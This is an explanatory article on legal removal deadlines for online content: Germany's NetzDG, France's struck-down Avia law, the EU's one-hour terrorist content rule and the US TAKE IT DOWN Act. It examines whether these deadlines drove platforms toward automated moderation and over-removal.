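# Legal removal deadlines as a driver of automated content moderation

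## What removal deadlines are and how platforms review content

A removal deadline is a legal time limit for an online platform to remove content or block access to it. The time runs from a defined event, such as a user's complaint or an order from a public authority. Germany passed an influential early law in 2017, with limits of 24 hours and seven days. France, the European Union, the United States and India followed with limits of between one hour and 48 hours, though France's never took effect. Over the same years, the large platforms began using software for much of their moderation, the work of deciding which posts stay up. A common and plausible explanation is that the deadlines led to this change, because people cannot judge large numbers of difficult posts within hours. A rival explanation is that platforms receive more posts than they could pay people to read, with or without a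 legal limit.

In EU law, a hosting service provider is any company that stores content for its users, including small file hosts as well as Facebook and YouTube.

### The path of one post

Suppose a user uploads a two-minute video of masked gunmen reading a statement. It may be a militant group's recruitment film or footage a journalist is using to report on the group. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which covers terrorist content online, exempts material published for journalistic, educational, artistic or research purposes, and it calls for an assessment of the true purpose.

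Before anyone else sees the video, the platform's software may check it. Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of the upload with fingerprints of material that the platform or its partners have already banned. A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely new content is to break a rule. A match or a high score can block the video outright or send it to a human reviewer. Both are forms of proactive detection, in which the platform searches for banned content before anyone complains. This footage is new and its score is low, so the video goes up.

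Some days later the platform receives a message about the video. If a user or an organisation sent it to report that the video is illegal, the message is a notice. The *Digital Services Act* (2022), the European Union's general law on online platforms, requires hosting services to accept notices electronically from anyone and to make it easy for senders to explain why the content is illegal (in its article on *Notice and action mechanisms*). A public authority can instead send a removal order, a binding instruction to remove specified content. Under the 2021 regulation, the order must contain the exact web address, a statement of reasons and a time stamp. An authority can also send a referral, a non-binding request for the platform to check the video against its own rules. The platform then makes the final decision.

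A notice or a referral then joins a queue for review. In human review, a person looks at the item and makes the decision before it takes effect. The reviewer can apply either the law or the platform's terms of service, which are its own rules on what users may post. Terms of service are usually easier to apply, because the company wrote them and can make them as broad as it likes. Under a rule against all footage from a named group, the reviewer could decide the case of the gunmen in seconds. To find that the same video illegally incites terrorism under the 2021 regulation, the reviewer would have to conclude that it advocates terrorist offences and causes a danger that someone will commit one.

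The platform may leave the video up, remove it everywhere or block it in one country. Removing a lawful video, whether by error or out of caution, is called over-removal. The uploader can then appeal to the platform or go to court. If software removed the video, the appeal may be the first time a person looks at it. Under the European Union's regulation on terrorist content, a provider has one hour to carry out a removal order, but two weeks to tell an uploader the outcome of a complaint about content it removed under its own measures. A news clip restored after two weeks has probably lost most of its audience.

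### The older rule: act "expeditiously"

Fixed deadlines were added to a vaguer standard that already applied across Europe. Under the European Union's Directive on electronic commerce (2000), a host is not liable for what its users store if it does not actually know that the material is illegal. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once the host has such knowledge or awareness, it keeps its protection only if it "acts expeditiously to remove or to disable access to the information". The directive sets no deadline in hours, so if somebody sues, a court decides afterwards whether the host acted quickly enough. The court can allow more time for a disputed defamation claim than for an open threat.

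The directive also forbids member states to impose a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store. A host risks little from illegal content it does not know about, but a precise notice can give it that knowledge, and it then has to act. If it acts too slowly, it loses its protection from liability. This rule does not impose a fine, and a claimant or prosecutor still has to show that national law makes the host liable.

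The same directive allows member states to establish procedures for removing illegal information, which let Germany set stricter rules, including time limits. The German Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Draft Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017) presented these limits as a more specific version of platforms' existing duty to act once they know about illegal content. The ministry concluded that the limits involved no new intrusion on freedom of expression, because platforms already had to delete unlawful posts. That conclusion holds only if the time available for a decision doesn't affect its outcome, and most of the later dispute about deadlines is over whether it does.

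### From voluntary promises to fixed times

Governments first tried to speed up removals through voluntary agreements. In 2015 the EU began a programme of cooperation with hosting companies against terrorist content. The same year, the German justice ministry, worried by the spread of hate speech on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, set up a task force with social network operators. The companies promised to review and delete, within 24 hours, most of the illegal posts that users reported, and to employ teams of linguists and legal experts to do this work.

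Two days after the Brussels attacks of 22 March 2016, EU justice and interior ministers announced that the European Commission, the EU's executive, would develop a code of conduct against online hate speech by June. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to it on 31 May. The *Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online* commits the companies to have dedicated teams review most valid notifications in less than 24 hours and remove content "if necessary". A notification is valid unless it is too imprecise or poorly substantiated. Reviewers apply the company's own rules first and then, where necessary, national law. The code contains no penalty for companies that fail to meet these commitments.

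That order of review drew the sharpest criticism. Two digital-rights groups, EDRi and Access Now, withdrew from the Commission's forum with the companies on the day of the agreement. In a statement that Mike Masnick quoted in Techdirt's *Top Internet Companies Agree To Vague Notice & Takedown Rules* (2016), they objected that the code ranked the law below private terms of service, and warned that companies might delete legal but controversial posts. Masnick expected wide abuse of the notification system. The groups' objection stayed relevant after 2016 because a company under pressure to act quickly has a reason to apply its own rules, which don't require it to decide whether anything is illegal.

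Early results disappointed the European Commission, whose *Fighting illegal online hate speech* (2016) reported in December that the companies were reviewing only 40% of notifications within 24 hours and that 28% of notifications led to removal. The German Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection cited a check from January and February 2017 by jugendschutz.net, a youth-protection body, in which YouTube deleted criminal content in 90% of cases, Facebook in 39% and Twitter in 1%. The ministry declared the voluntary measures inadequate and completed a draft law in March.

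By May 2017, according to the European Commission's follow-up factsheet, *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, the companies were assessing 51.4% of notifications within 24 hours, which just met the target. Facebook's removal rate had risen from 28.3% to 66.5%, and Twitter's had roughly doubled to just over 37%. The German parliament's act nevertheless became law that September. Neither set of numbers is enough to determine whether the voluntary approach was failing, because removal rates depend heavily on what the testers choose to report, as YouTube's 90% in the German check and 48.5% in the Commission's first round suggest. A low rate can also mean either that a platform ignored illegal posts or that it correctly left lawful ones up.

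More companies joined the code over the following years. In January 2025, the European Commission announced the integration of a revised version into the framework of the Digital Services Act, according to the Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*.

eucrim's *Regulation addressing the dissemination of terrorist content passed* explains that EU legislators wanted a fixed deadline for removing terrorist content because of how it spreads. They believed it does most harm in the first hours after it appears. On that view, even a 24-hour limit would be too late to prevent most of the harm.

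### Four choices that define a deadline

Legal removal deadlines can place very different demands on platforms, depending mostly on what triggers the deadline, how long the platform has to act, who decides that the content is illegal, and what the penalty is for missing the deadline.

The number of items subject to a deadline depends largely on what starts it. Any user can file a complaint in a minute, and thousands can complain about the same lawful post. An authority has to write a reasoned order, which limits how many it can send. Under the German, EU and American laws, the time runs from receipt and includes nights and weekends, so the longer an item waits in the queue, the less time is left to review it.

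The German ministry and France's Constitutional Council disagreed about whether 24 hours is enough time to remove "manifestly" unlawful content. The ministry considered the limit reasonable because it defined such content as content whose illegality is evident without substantive testing. It allowed seven days for everything else, with the stated aim of preventing time pressure from leading networks to delete posts. France's 2020 law on online hate, known as the Avia law, also applied its 24-hour limit to manifestly unlawful content, but the Council called the limit "extremely short", in the English text of the ruling that Patrick Breyer published in *French law on illegal content online ruled unconstitutional*. It reasoned that platforms must examine everything users report to find the manifestly unlawful items, that some of the offences are legally technical or depend on context, and that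 many reports may be unfounded. The Council's argument seems stronger, because limiting the deadline to easy cases saves little time if reviewers must first separate them from the hard ones.

Who decides whether content is illegal matters at least as much as the length of the deadline. A platform that has to make the legal judgment itself needs time to do so. If an authority has already decided, the platform only has to authenticate the order, find the item and take it down, and an hour may be enough. The drawback is that the authority's decision takes effect before any judge has seen the case. The Constitutional Council struck down a one-hour limit in the same French law partly because a host could not obtain a court ruling before it had to comply.

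Penalties influence what a platform does when it is unsure whether to remove a post. Germany's law punished systematic failure to handle complaints properly, not a single missed post, according to The Future of Free Speech (2023), a free-expression research group. The French law fined each failure, from the first one. *France* (2020), from the US Library of Congress, reports that France's human rights commission had warned that very high fines and a short time for evaluation would push platforms towards over-censorship, and the Constitutional Council agreed. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images shared without the subject's consent, makes removal the safer choice for a platform in doubt. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a platform which follows the Act's process is protected from claims over removing such images, even if they turn out to be lawful.

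| Law | What starts the clock | How long it runs | Who decides that the content is illegal | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 2017 | User's complaint | 24 hours if manifestly unlawful; otherwise 7 days as a rule | Platform | Fine of up to €50 million for a company |
| France 2020 (struck down) | User's report, or authority's request | 24 hours after a report; 1 hour after a request | Platform after a report; authority after a request | €250,000 fine; also a year in prison under the 1-hour limit |
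| EU 2021 | Removal order | 1 hour | Authority | Up to 4% of global turnover for systematic or persistent failure |
| US 2025 | Valid request from the person depicted | 48 hours | Platform, by checking the request | Federal Trade Commission action for an unfair or deceptive practice |
| India 2026 | Court order or government notification | 3 hours | Court or government | Loss of protection from liability |

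### No clock starts at upload

In every row, the deadline runs from a message sent to the platform. A video that nobody reports can therefore stay online for years without breaching a deadline. A platform that never searches for illegal content can comply in full if it handles its notices and orders on time.

The German ministry stated that its draft law created no general obligation to search. The draft required networks to remove every copy of an unlawful post on their platform, but the version that parliament passed, the Bundestag's *Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017), does not. American law requires somewhat more. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) explains that a platform must remove known identical copies along with the image in the request. Finding those copies may well require hash matching, but the duty still begins with the request.

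EU law comes closest to requiring providers to search for terrorist content through a rule separate from the removal deadline. If an authority finds that a provider is exposed to terrorist content, for example because the provider has received two or more final removal orders in twelve months, the provider must take "specific measures", which are extra protections against such content. The provider chooses the measures, and the regulation states that this requirement includes no general duty to monitor and no obligation to use automated tools.

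Large platforms now run much of their detection at upload or soon afterwards, before any legal deadline has begun. Deadlines can explain why a company handles complaints quickly, but they do not by themselves explain why it also searches for content that nobody has complained about.

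## Deadlines that start with a user's complaint: Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act (*Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, or NetzDG) is the best-documented case of a removal deadline that any user can start, because it made platforms publish how many complaints they received and what they did about them. Tworek and Leerssen (2019) explain in *An Analysis of Germany’s NetzDG Law* that the law was meant to enforce 22 existing provisions of the criminal code online, including those on incitement to hatred, insult, defamation and threats, and created no new offences. They cite a March 2018 poll in which 87% of voters approved of the law and 5% disapproved.

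### What the Act required

The Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017) applied to profit-making platforms where users share any kind of content with one another or with the public. It exempted networks with fewer than two million registered users in Germany. It did not cover journalistic sites, messaging services or platforms for one specific kind of content at all. The justice ministry expected the law to affect mainly three networks, and possibly seven more.

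A covered network had to offer a procedure for complaints (the Act's word for notices) that was easy to recognise, directly accessible and permanently available. It had to look at each complaint immediately and check whether the content was unlawful. It had to remove or block manifestly unlawful content within 24 hours of receiving the complaint, unless it had agreed on a longer period with the law enforcement authority. For other unlawful content, the limit was "generally" seven days.

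The Act gave two grounds for exceeding the seven days. The first applied when the decision depended on whether a factual claim was false, or clearly depended on other facts outside the post. If a post accuses a local councillor of taking bribes, for example, no reviewer can tell from the text whether it is defamatory, so the network could give the user a chance to respond before deciding. Under the second, a network could refer the case to a recognised self-regulation institution, an independent body funded by several networks, if it did so within the seven days and agreed to accept the decision. The institution had to guarantee expert analysis within a further seven days.

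Referral could have taken the hardest cases away from reviewers working against a deadline, but it was meant for very few. In *Germany's NetzDG*, a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Echikson and Knodt (2018) report that Google and Facebook chose an existing youth-protection body, the FSM, where panels of three lawyers would decide five to ten high-profile cases a month. As far as Tworek and Leerssen could tell, the platforms had not consulted it by early 2019. They asked outside lawyers instead, though also rarely, with Google doing so in 40 cases, Facebook in 54 and Twitter in 107 in the first half of 2018.

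The rules on fines concerned the complaint system as a whole. A company could be fined for failing to provide a proper procedure, monitor it, correct organisational deficiencies, train its reviewers or publish its reports. Leaving up a single unlawful post was not a listed ground for a fine. The Act set a maximum of €5 million but referred to a general rule that multiplied this by ten for companies, hence the familiar figure of €50 million. The Federal Office of Justice, which imposed the fines, needed a court to confirm that a particular post was unlawful before it could rely on that claim.

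Removing lawful posts is not on the list either. The court check applied only to posts that a network had left up, so it could not correct excessive removal. ARTICLE 19's *Germany* (2017), an analysis by a free-expression organisation, made this objection before the deadlines took effect. It called for the Act's repeal but suggested keeping the reporting duty in a separate law.

### Six years in force

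The Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) entered into force on 1 October 2017 and gave networks three months to set up their procedures, so the deadlines applied from the start of 2018. EU law later displaced them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's overview, *Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2024), the Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and generally since 17 February 2024. The German law that implements it took effect on 14 May 2024 and repealed the NetzDG's sections on complaint handling and reporting. The NetzDG now mainly requires networks to name someone in Germany who can receive legal documents, with a fine of up to €500,000 for failing to do so. The authorities can still finish proceedings they opened under the old rules.

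The Digital Services Act has no equivalent of the Network Enforcement Act's 24-hour and seven-day deadlines. In February 2024, the Bavarian State Government summarised the new duty as deciding on users' complaints promptly and carefully. Bavaria's justice minister, Georg Eisenreich, wanted tougher penalties for networks that neglect this duty, including criminal penalties in serious cases. The change makes early 2024 a useful dividing line for comparing moderation with and without fixed deadlines.

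### Company rules first, German law second

Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, found that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter all checked a post twice when a user in Germany complained about it under the Act. A reviewer first compared the post with the company's own terms of service and, if it broke them, removed it, normally worldwide. If it didn't, the company checked it against German criminal law and blocked it only in Germany if it broke that law. At Facebook, a separate team with legal training did the second check. Echikson and Knodt say Twitter was an exception and applied German law first, but Tworek and Leerssen agree with Heldt that Twitter started with its own rules.

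The companies had good reasons for this order. A decision under a global rule can apply everywhere, while a decision under German law has to be repeated for each country with a similar offence. Applying criminal law also takes more skilled staff, who cost more. Echikson and Knodt add that content a company removes under its own rules does not expose it to the Act's fines.

The order of the checks also affected what the public could learn. The Act required figures only on complaints about unlawful content, and the companies counted only complaints that users filed expressly under the Act. They left out complaints made through the ordinary report button, even if the post was plainly criminal and the company removed it within the hour. Facebook also left out whatever it removed at the first step, according to Echikson and Knodt. In the first half of 2018 it blocked 74 items in Germany for incitement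 to hatred, while it removed about six million items worldwide under its own rules on hate speech. The two figures cover different territories, so their ratio means little, but they suggest that the official reports captured a very small part of the company's moderation. YouTube was more open and reported the two grounds for removal separately. Most of its removals after complaints under the Act were based on its own rules.

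Tworek and Leerssen suggest that the Act's most important effect may have been faster and more consistent enforcement of company rules within Germany. This is plausible, but the reports contain no comparable figures from before 2018 that could confirm it. A change to the rules themselves would be a more lasting effect. Heldt thought that adapting them to national laws might cost platforms too much. Platforms could instead broaden their global rules to cover several definitions of hate speech, and so restrict more speech than the individual national laws require.

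The government later tried to close these gaps. A draft amendment required networks to report the order in which they applied the law and their own terms, and the step at which each removal happened. The amended Act, which the University of Bonn's *NetzDG Synopse* sets beside the original, defines a complaint as any request to remove or block content, unless the request plainly does not allege that the content is unlawful. Under that definition, clicking the ordinary report button can count as a complaint.

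### What the platforms reported

The first reports covered January to June 2018. Several researchers studied them closely, including Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann in *NetzDG-Berichte*, an analysis for a Berlin internet research institute. Change.org, a petition site with about five million German users, also had to report.

| Platform | Items reported | Items removed or blocked | Share of removals made within 24 hours | Staff handling complaints |
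|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 (21.2%) | 76.4% | 65 |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 (27.1%) | 93.0% | About 100 |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 (10.8%) | 97.9% | Over 50 |
| Change.org | 1,257 | 332 (26.4%) | 92.7% | 4 |

The published studies disagree on two of these figures. Echikson and Knodt give YouTube's total as 241,827, as do Gollatz and colleagues, but both studies' removal rate of 27.1% fits only the 214,827 in Heldt's article, so two digits were probably swapped. For Twitter, Echikson and Knodt give 93.8% within 24 hours, but the counts in the Berlin analysis, 28,044 out of 28,645, yield 97.9%.

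The 24-hour column covers only content that platforms removed. Platforms rejected most complaints, but the Act did not require them to report how long this took, so it is unknown whether a typical rejection took an hour or five days.

Judging by the staff numbers, people could probably handle this volume. If YouTube's dedicated team had dealt with every reported item alone, each member would have decided about 12 a day, weekends included. At Twitter, each would have decided about 29. The real load at YouTube was probably lighter, because the team dealt only with posts that had already passed the check against company rules. Heldt concluded from the reports that software had by no means replaced human reviewers. YouTube ran every upload through filters and presented this as an extra contribution to compliance, but it also stated that algorithms cannot tell terrorist propaganda from critical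 reporting on terrorist groups. In their reports, Facebook mentioned no software for these complaints, and Twitter did not disclose what tools it used.

Almost a quarter of Facebook's removals took longer than 24 hours, even though its 65 employees handling complaints under the Act had fewer than five items each per month. A long queue can hardly explain the delays. Some decisions under criminal law are probably slow however many people are available, especially if the company waits for an outside lawyer's opinion. The Act's seven-day limit allowed for this.

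Change.org met the deadlines after a modest setup effort of about €5,000 and 30 working days. Its staff told Echikson and Knodt that the international team prioritised complaints under the German law, sometimes at the expense of complaints from other countries. A deadline can thus speed up the handling of one country's complaints by slowing down another's, and the delay will not appear in the favoured country's figures.

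Echikson and Knodt also concluded from the German experience that the EU's then-proposed one-hour limit on terrorist content was feasible without unnecessary disruption or cost. The figures do not support this, because they count a removal after 23 hours as a success.

### Why Facebook received so few complaints

Facebook had the most users of the three large networks but by far the fewest complaints. Heldt counted 886 in the first half of 2018, which named the 1,704 items in the table, and 500 in the second half. YouTube's total rose to 250,957 in the second half and Twitter's fell slightly to 256,462, so the gap lasted beyond the first few months.

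The main explanation is the design of the form. YouTube and Twitter added an option for the German law to the reporting menu beside each post. Facebook's menu offered only categories from its own rules, such as nudity and harassment. To complain under the Act, a Facebook user had to leave the post and find a separate link next to the company's legal information. Facebook's form then warned that false statements could be punishable by law, but Heldt points out that this rule does not apply to statements made to a private company. She concluded that Facebook seemed to be pushing users away from the procedure. Google told Echikson and Knodt that much of the increase in its complaints came from its simpler form rather than the Act.

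No company had been fined when the CEPS study appeared in November 2018. The authorities later fined Facebook for making the complaint form too hard to find, as The Future of Free Speech reports, and a case against the messaging service Telegram was still pending in December 2023. The Facebook fine did not concern slow removals, but it was sensible under this type of law, because a deadline that starts with a complaint puts little pressure on a platform that makes complaining difficult.

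### Did the Act cause over-removal?

Before the Act took effect, critics argued that tight deadlines and heavy fines would lead platforms to grant most complaints without examining them properly. David Kaye, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued that many decisions would require examining a statement's context in depth, which companies would not be able to do. Tworek and Leerssen quote Wenzel Michalski of Human Rights Watch as saying that the law "turns private companies into overzealous censors to avoid steep fines". According to Gollatz and colleagues, civil rights groups and industry bodies also told the European Commission that handing such decisions to companies would encourage the use of automated filters.

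The law's first days seemed to prove its critics right. On 1 January 2018 Twitter and Facebook took down a post by Beatrix von Storch, a politician of the far-right AfD, about "barbaric, gang-raping Muslim hordes of men". Twitter then suspended the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic* for mocking her.

Echikson and Knodt nevertheless found little evidence of widespread blocking. Their main argument was that the large platforms rejected roughly three quarters or more of the complaints, which is hard to reconcile with a practice of "take down, ask later". They also found no further press reports of doubtful removals after the first incidents, although Heldt mentions that companies removed satire and harmless pictures without ever explaining why. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist content online, supported the study, and one of the study's two authors worked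 there. This is some reason for caution, but the rejection rates come from the companies' own reports.

Those rates refute the simplest prediction, that platforms would remove almost everything users complained about, but they do not show that the removals were correct. Suppose users send 1,000 complaints, 100 of them about posts that are unlawful under German law, and the platform removes 212 posts, including all the unlawful ones. It has rejected almost four fifths of the complaints, about as many as Facebook did, yet more than half of the posts it removed were lawful. To find out whether something like this happened, researchers would have to read the removed posts, as some later did. The companies published only totals, and Gollatz and colleagues noted that outsiders had no access to the raw data needed to check them.

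The European Commission's checks of its voluntary code on hate speech are just as ambiguous. The share of reported items that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed in Germany rose from 52% in December 2016 to 100% about a year later. The companies may have become more accurate, or they may have stopped reviewing reports closely as the Act's deadlines approached. The 100% figure covers only about 200 items, all reported by two specialist organisations whose reports were probably better founded than those of ordinary users.

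The critics were right that the Act contained no penalty for removing too much, but users could sue over removals. In August 2018 a higher regional court in Dresden allowed Facebook to delete hate speech that broke no German law. Later that month, a court of the same rank in Munich ruled that Facebook could not delete posts that were lawful in Germany. These rulings gave conflicting guidance to a company unsure about a post, and a lawsuit over one deleted post was in any case a much smaller threat than a fine in the millions.

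The prediction about filters is harder to judge because the Act's reports covered complaints, so they would not have shown any growth in software that removes posts before anyone complains. YouTube began using machine learning against illegal content in June 2017, some months before the deadlines applied. It could have been preparing for the law, but it could equally have been responding to other pressures.

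### France: the same 24 hours without the safeguards

Laetitia Avia, a member of the French National Assembly, proposed a bill modelled on the German Act, and Parliament adopted it in May 2020. The law kept the 24-hour limit for manifestly unlawful content but dropped much of what had made the German version tolerable to platforms. Platforms could not refer difficult cases to an outside body, and a single failure to remove a post could lead to a criminal fine. A second rule gave platforms one hour to remove terrorist content or child sexual abuse material at the request of an administrative authority.

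On 18 June 2020 the Constitutional Council struck down both rules. It accepted that parliament may restrict speech to prevent abuses, but only if the restrictions are necessary, suitable and proportionate. It objected to the one-hour rule because there was too little time to reach a court, the authority alone decided what was illegal, and an appeal would not suspend the duty to remove.

The Council objected to the 24-hour rule because it gave platforms little time to make difficult judgments, involved no judge before removal, and imposed penalties from the first failure. The one provision that might have excused an honest mistake was also unclearly worded. The Council concluded that this combination could only encourage platforms to remove whatever users reported, whether or not it was manifestly unlawful.

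This argument was about incentives and used no data on how platforms behaved. Platforms in Germany rejected most complaints, according to figures that had been public for almost two years, but the German law tolerated individual errors and allowed more time for hard cases. Nobody can know how the same companies would have acted if every wrong rejection had put them at risk of a criminal fine. The most reasonable reading seems to be that the penalty matters more than the number of hours, which would reconcile the German figures with the argument.

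### The United States: 48 hours for intimate images

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 applies a 48-hour deadline of the same type to a much narrower category, non-consensual intimate images, whether real photographs or made with AI. IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, guidance from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the law covers services that "primarily" offer a forum for user-generated content, not only social media.

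The narrow scope makes the reviewer's task easier in some respects. Only the person in the image or someone acting for them can make the request, so thousands of strangers cannot start the deadline by complaining about the same lawful post. The reviewer also does not need to interpret a joke or a slogan. Consent is harder to establish because the image rarely shows it, and a platform will usually have to take the requester's word for it.

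The American law's incentives are closer to those of the French law than to those of the German one. According to *FTC Begins Enforcing the Take It Down Act* (2026), a briefing by the compliance firm Tech Jack Solutions, each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088, even without a systematic failure. Because platforms face this penalty but are protected if they remove a lawful image in good faith, they have little reason to reject a doubtful request. Someone could exploit this by sending a false request to suppress a lawful image.

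The American law also covers known identical copies, a duty that the German parliament had dropped from its own bill. Echikson and Knodt blamed this omission on lobbying by the technology industry and thought it a serious weakness, because users had to report the same video each time it reappeared. They cited a Counter Extremism Project study of ISIS videos on YouTube, which found that 91% had been uploaded more than once. Because a large platform can hardly find such copies by hand, this duty favours automation more directly than the deadline does, although the software only has to recognise an image, not judge it.

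The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal rules on 19 May 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 companies the week before, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their obligations (FTC, 2026). The agency also opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore a valid request or offer no way to make one. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) describes further warning letters to sites that use software to turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. In September the agency was still inviting complaints about missed deadlines (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

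None of these steps is a penalty. In September 2026, James Strahler received the first prison sentence under the Act, 15 years (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). He was sentenced under the Act's criminal provisions, which apply to people who publish such images, not to the platforms that host them. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or reject, so outsiders will find it harder to judge the effects of the 48-hour limit than those of the German deadlines.

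## Deadlines that start with an official order: the EU's one-hour rule

Under the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since 7 June 2022, a public authority makes the legal judgment that Germany's law left to the platform, and the provider has one hour to act on it. This should make the provider's task easier, but the rule still affects how providers review content, including content that no order mentions.

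The regulation applies to every hosting service that makes users' content available to the public in the EU, regardless of the service's size or where it is based. It does not cover email or private messaging. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a legal representative in the EU, and every provider must name a contact point that can receive orders electronically.

### The authority's assessment

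Each member state decides which of its authorities can send removal orders. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied the regulation at the European Commission's request and reported in January 2026 that these authorities included police forces, intelligence services, prosecutors and media regulators. It found that courts were involved in only a few countries.

Before sending an order, the authority has to decide that the material does one of five things: incites terrorist offences, asks people to commit them, asks people to take part in a terrorist group's activities, gives instructions for weapons or attacks, or threatens an attack. Under the EU rule, officials should consider the material's wording, context and potential for harm, and give weight to whether it comes from a person or group on the EU's terrorism sanctions list.

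Incitement is the hardest category to apply, because it includes glorifying terrorist acts. The regulation borrows its definitions from a directive on criminal offences, which courts apply after examining what the accused intended. An official with a video and a web address usually has much less evidence. Most of the experts FRA interviewed, including most of those who work for the authorities, wanted a clearer definition. Some officials said the uncertainty leads them to send orders only in clear-cut cases. In some countries, a second authority reviews an order before it goes out.

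The regulation sets no time limit for this assessment, so an authority can spend a week assessing a video before issuing an order, and the provider must then comply within an hour of receiving it.

An authority must explain the procedure and deadlines to a provider at least 12 hours before first sending it an order. A small host can use this time to arrange for someone to watch the inbox, but the authority does not have to identify the content. In an emergency, such as an imminent threat to life or footage of an attack still in progress, the authority can skip the warning. Later orders from the same authority arrive without notice.

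### One hour, with few excuses

The provider must remove the content, or block access to it throughout the EU, as quickly as it can and no later than an hour after the order arrives. It can leave the content up outside the EU. It must then tell the authority when it acted and keep a copy for six months, in case of an appeal or an investigation.

The regulation excuses a delay if the provider cannot comply for reasons beyond its control, including technical or operational reasons that it can objectively justify. A provider can also ask for clarification if the order contains manifest errors or too little information, such as a broken web address. In either case, it must inform the authority without undue delay, and the hour starts once the obstacle is gone or the clarification arrives. A provider cannot delay removal just because it believes the video is lawful journalism.

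It is less clear what happens if an order arrives at night when nobody is at work. Under the regulation's preamble, only providers that an authority has found to be exposed to terrorist content are expected to have round-the-clock contact points. But the one-hour deadline applies to every provider, and a company that chose not to have staff working at night would probably struggle to argue that the delay was beyond its control.

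### Review comes after removal

Suppose that at 11.40 on a Friday night, a Spanish authority orders a video site based in Ireland to take down footage of masked gunmen that a journalist has uploaded. The site must do so by 12.40. The Irish authority receives a copy of the order and has 72 hours to check whether it seriously or manifestly breaches the regulation or fundamental rights. The site can also request this check until late on Sunday night, and the Irish authority then has 72 hours to answer. If it finds a breach on Wednesday night, when the footage has been offline for five days, the order loses its effect and the site must restore the footage immediately, unless its own terms of service forbid it.

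The journalist has the same right to request a check, within 48 hours of receiving the reasons for the removal. The site must tell the journalist about the removal, but it has to give the reasons only on request. The Spanish authority can forbid any disclosure for six weeks on grounds of public security, and can extend this by another six. The site and the journalist can both sue, but only in Spain.

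FRA considers the cross-border check an important safeguard, but warns that the reviewing authority may rely too heavily on the issuing authority's judgment. If the provider and the issuing authority are in the same country, there is no second authority to review the order, and only domestic remedies are available.

According to the European Commission (2024), nobody had challenged any of the orders that authorities sent up to the end of 2023. FRA also found that nobody had used the right to go to court. This is weak evidence about whether the orders were well founded. They may have been, but it could equally be that going to court is rarely worth the trouble, because an uploader may not know why the video was removed, may have to sue abroad and would win back a video that has lost most of its news value.

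### What refusal costs

Member states set the penalties, taking into account the provider's size, intent, record and cooperation. Fines of up to 4% of global turnover are for systematic or persistent failure. A single missed deadline can also bring a penalty, though the preamble suggests a formal warning for minor infringements.

The regulation's preamble also says that member states should ensure penalties do not encourage providers to remove lawful material. The list of punishable infringements partly serves this aim, since it covers providers that fail to restore content after a successful cross-border check and exposed providers whose own measures lack safeguards against wrongful removal. Germany's law contained nothing comparable. Even so, a provider that rightly suspects an order is mistaken is safer obeying it, because waiting breaches the rules and obeying does not.

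### What "specific measures" require

Removal orders can also affect the rest of a provider's service, because two final orders within 12 months can lead the authority in its home country to find that the provider is exposed to terrorist content, though this isn't automatic. An order becomes final when the time for an appeal runs out or an appeal confirms it. The regulation sets the same number of orders for a site with a thousand uploads a day as for one with millions.

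After such a finding, the provider must take specific measures and report on them within three months, and then once a year until the authority lifts the finding. The provider can hire more staff, add technical tools to find and remove content, make it easier for users to report posts, or choose other measures. If the authority considers the measures inadequate, it can demand more.

Under Article 5 of the European Union's regulation, a requirement to take specific measures "shall not include an obligation to use automated tools", nor a general obligation for providers "to monitor the information which they transmit or store". Providers that do use technical measures must have "appropriate and effective safeguards, in particular through human oversight and verification", to ensure accuracy and avoid removing material that is not terrorist content.

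These guarantees are limited. The same article requires the measures to be effective in reducing the provider's exposure. A file host with five employees and 50,000 uploads a day could hardly show this without software, even though nobody may order it to buy any. The clause on human oversight does not specify when a person must be involved, so it doesn't clearly require human review before a removal takes effect. A provider might argue that checking a sample of removals afterwards is enough. Under the preamble, authorities should examine whether a provider that uses automated tools has the capacity for oversight, but FRA found that authorities need more guidance on how to judge how the measures affect users' rights.

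### How often authorities use the power

The Commission's evaluation of the regulation is dated 26 November 2026 and listed as COM(2026) 643 in InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reported its main figures four days later. Between July 2023 and October 2026, member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders and sent almost 190,000 referrals, an average of about 85 orders and 4,750 referrals a month across the EU.

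The true totals may be somewhat higher. According to Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026), a news agency report in an Emirati newspaper, the figures appear to cover only what authorities sent through PERCI, a platform that the EU police agency Europol runs for this purpose. The figures' starting month supports that reading, because PERCI went live on 3 July 2023. Officials told FRA that some large providers insist on their own forms, which do not work with PERCI.

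Authorities now use removal orders more than they did at first. Pingen (2024), in *Report on the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Online*, reports around 350 orders by the end of 2023, when 23 member states had appointed authorities to issue them. If the two counts are comparable, authorities have since sent about 90 a month. Only 13 providers had received any orders by the end of 2023, and most orders still go to a few companies, mainly social media platforms.

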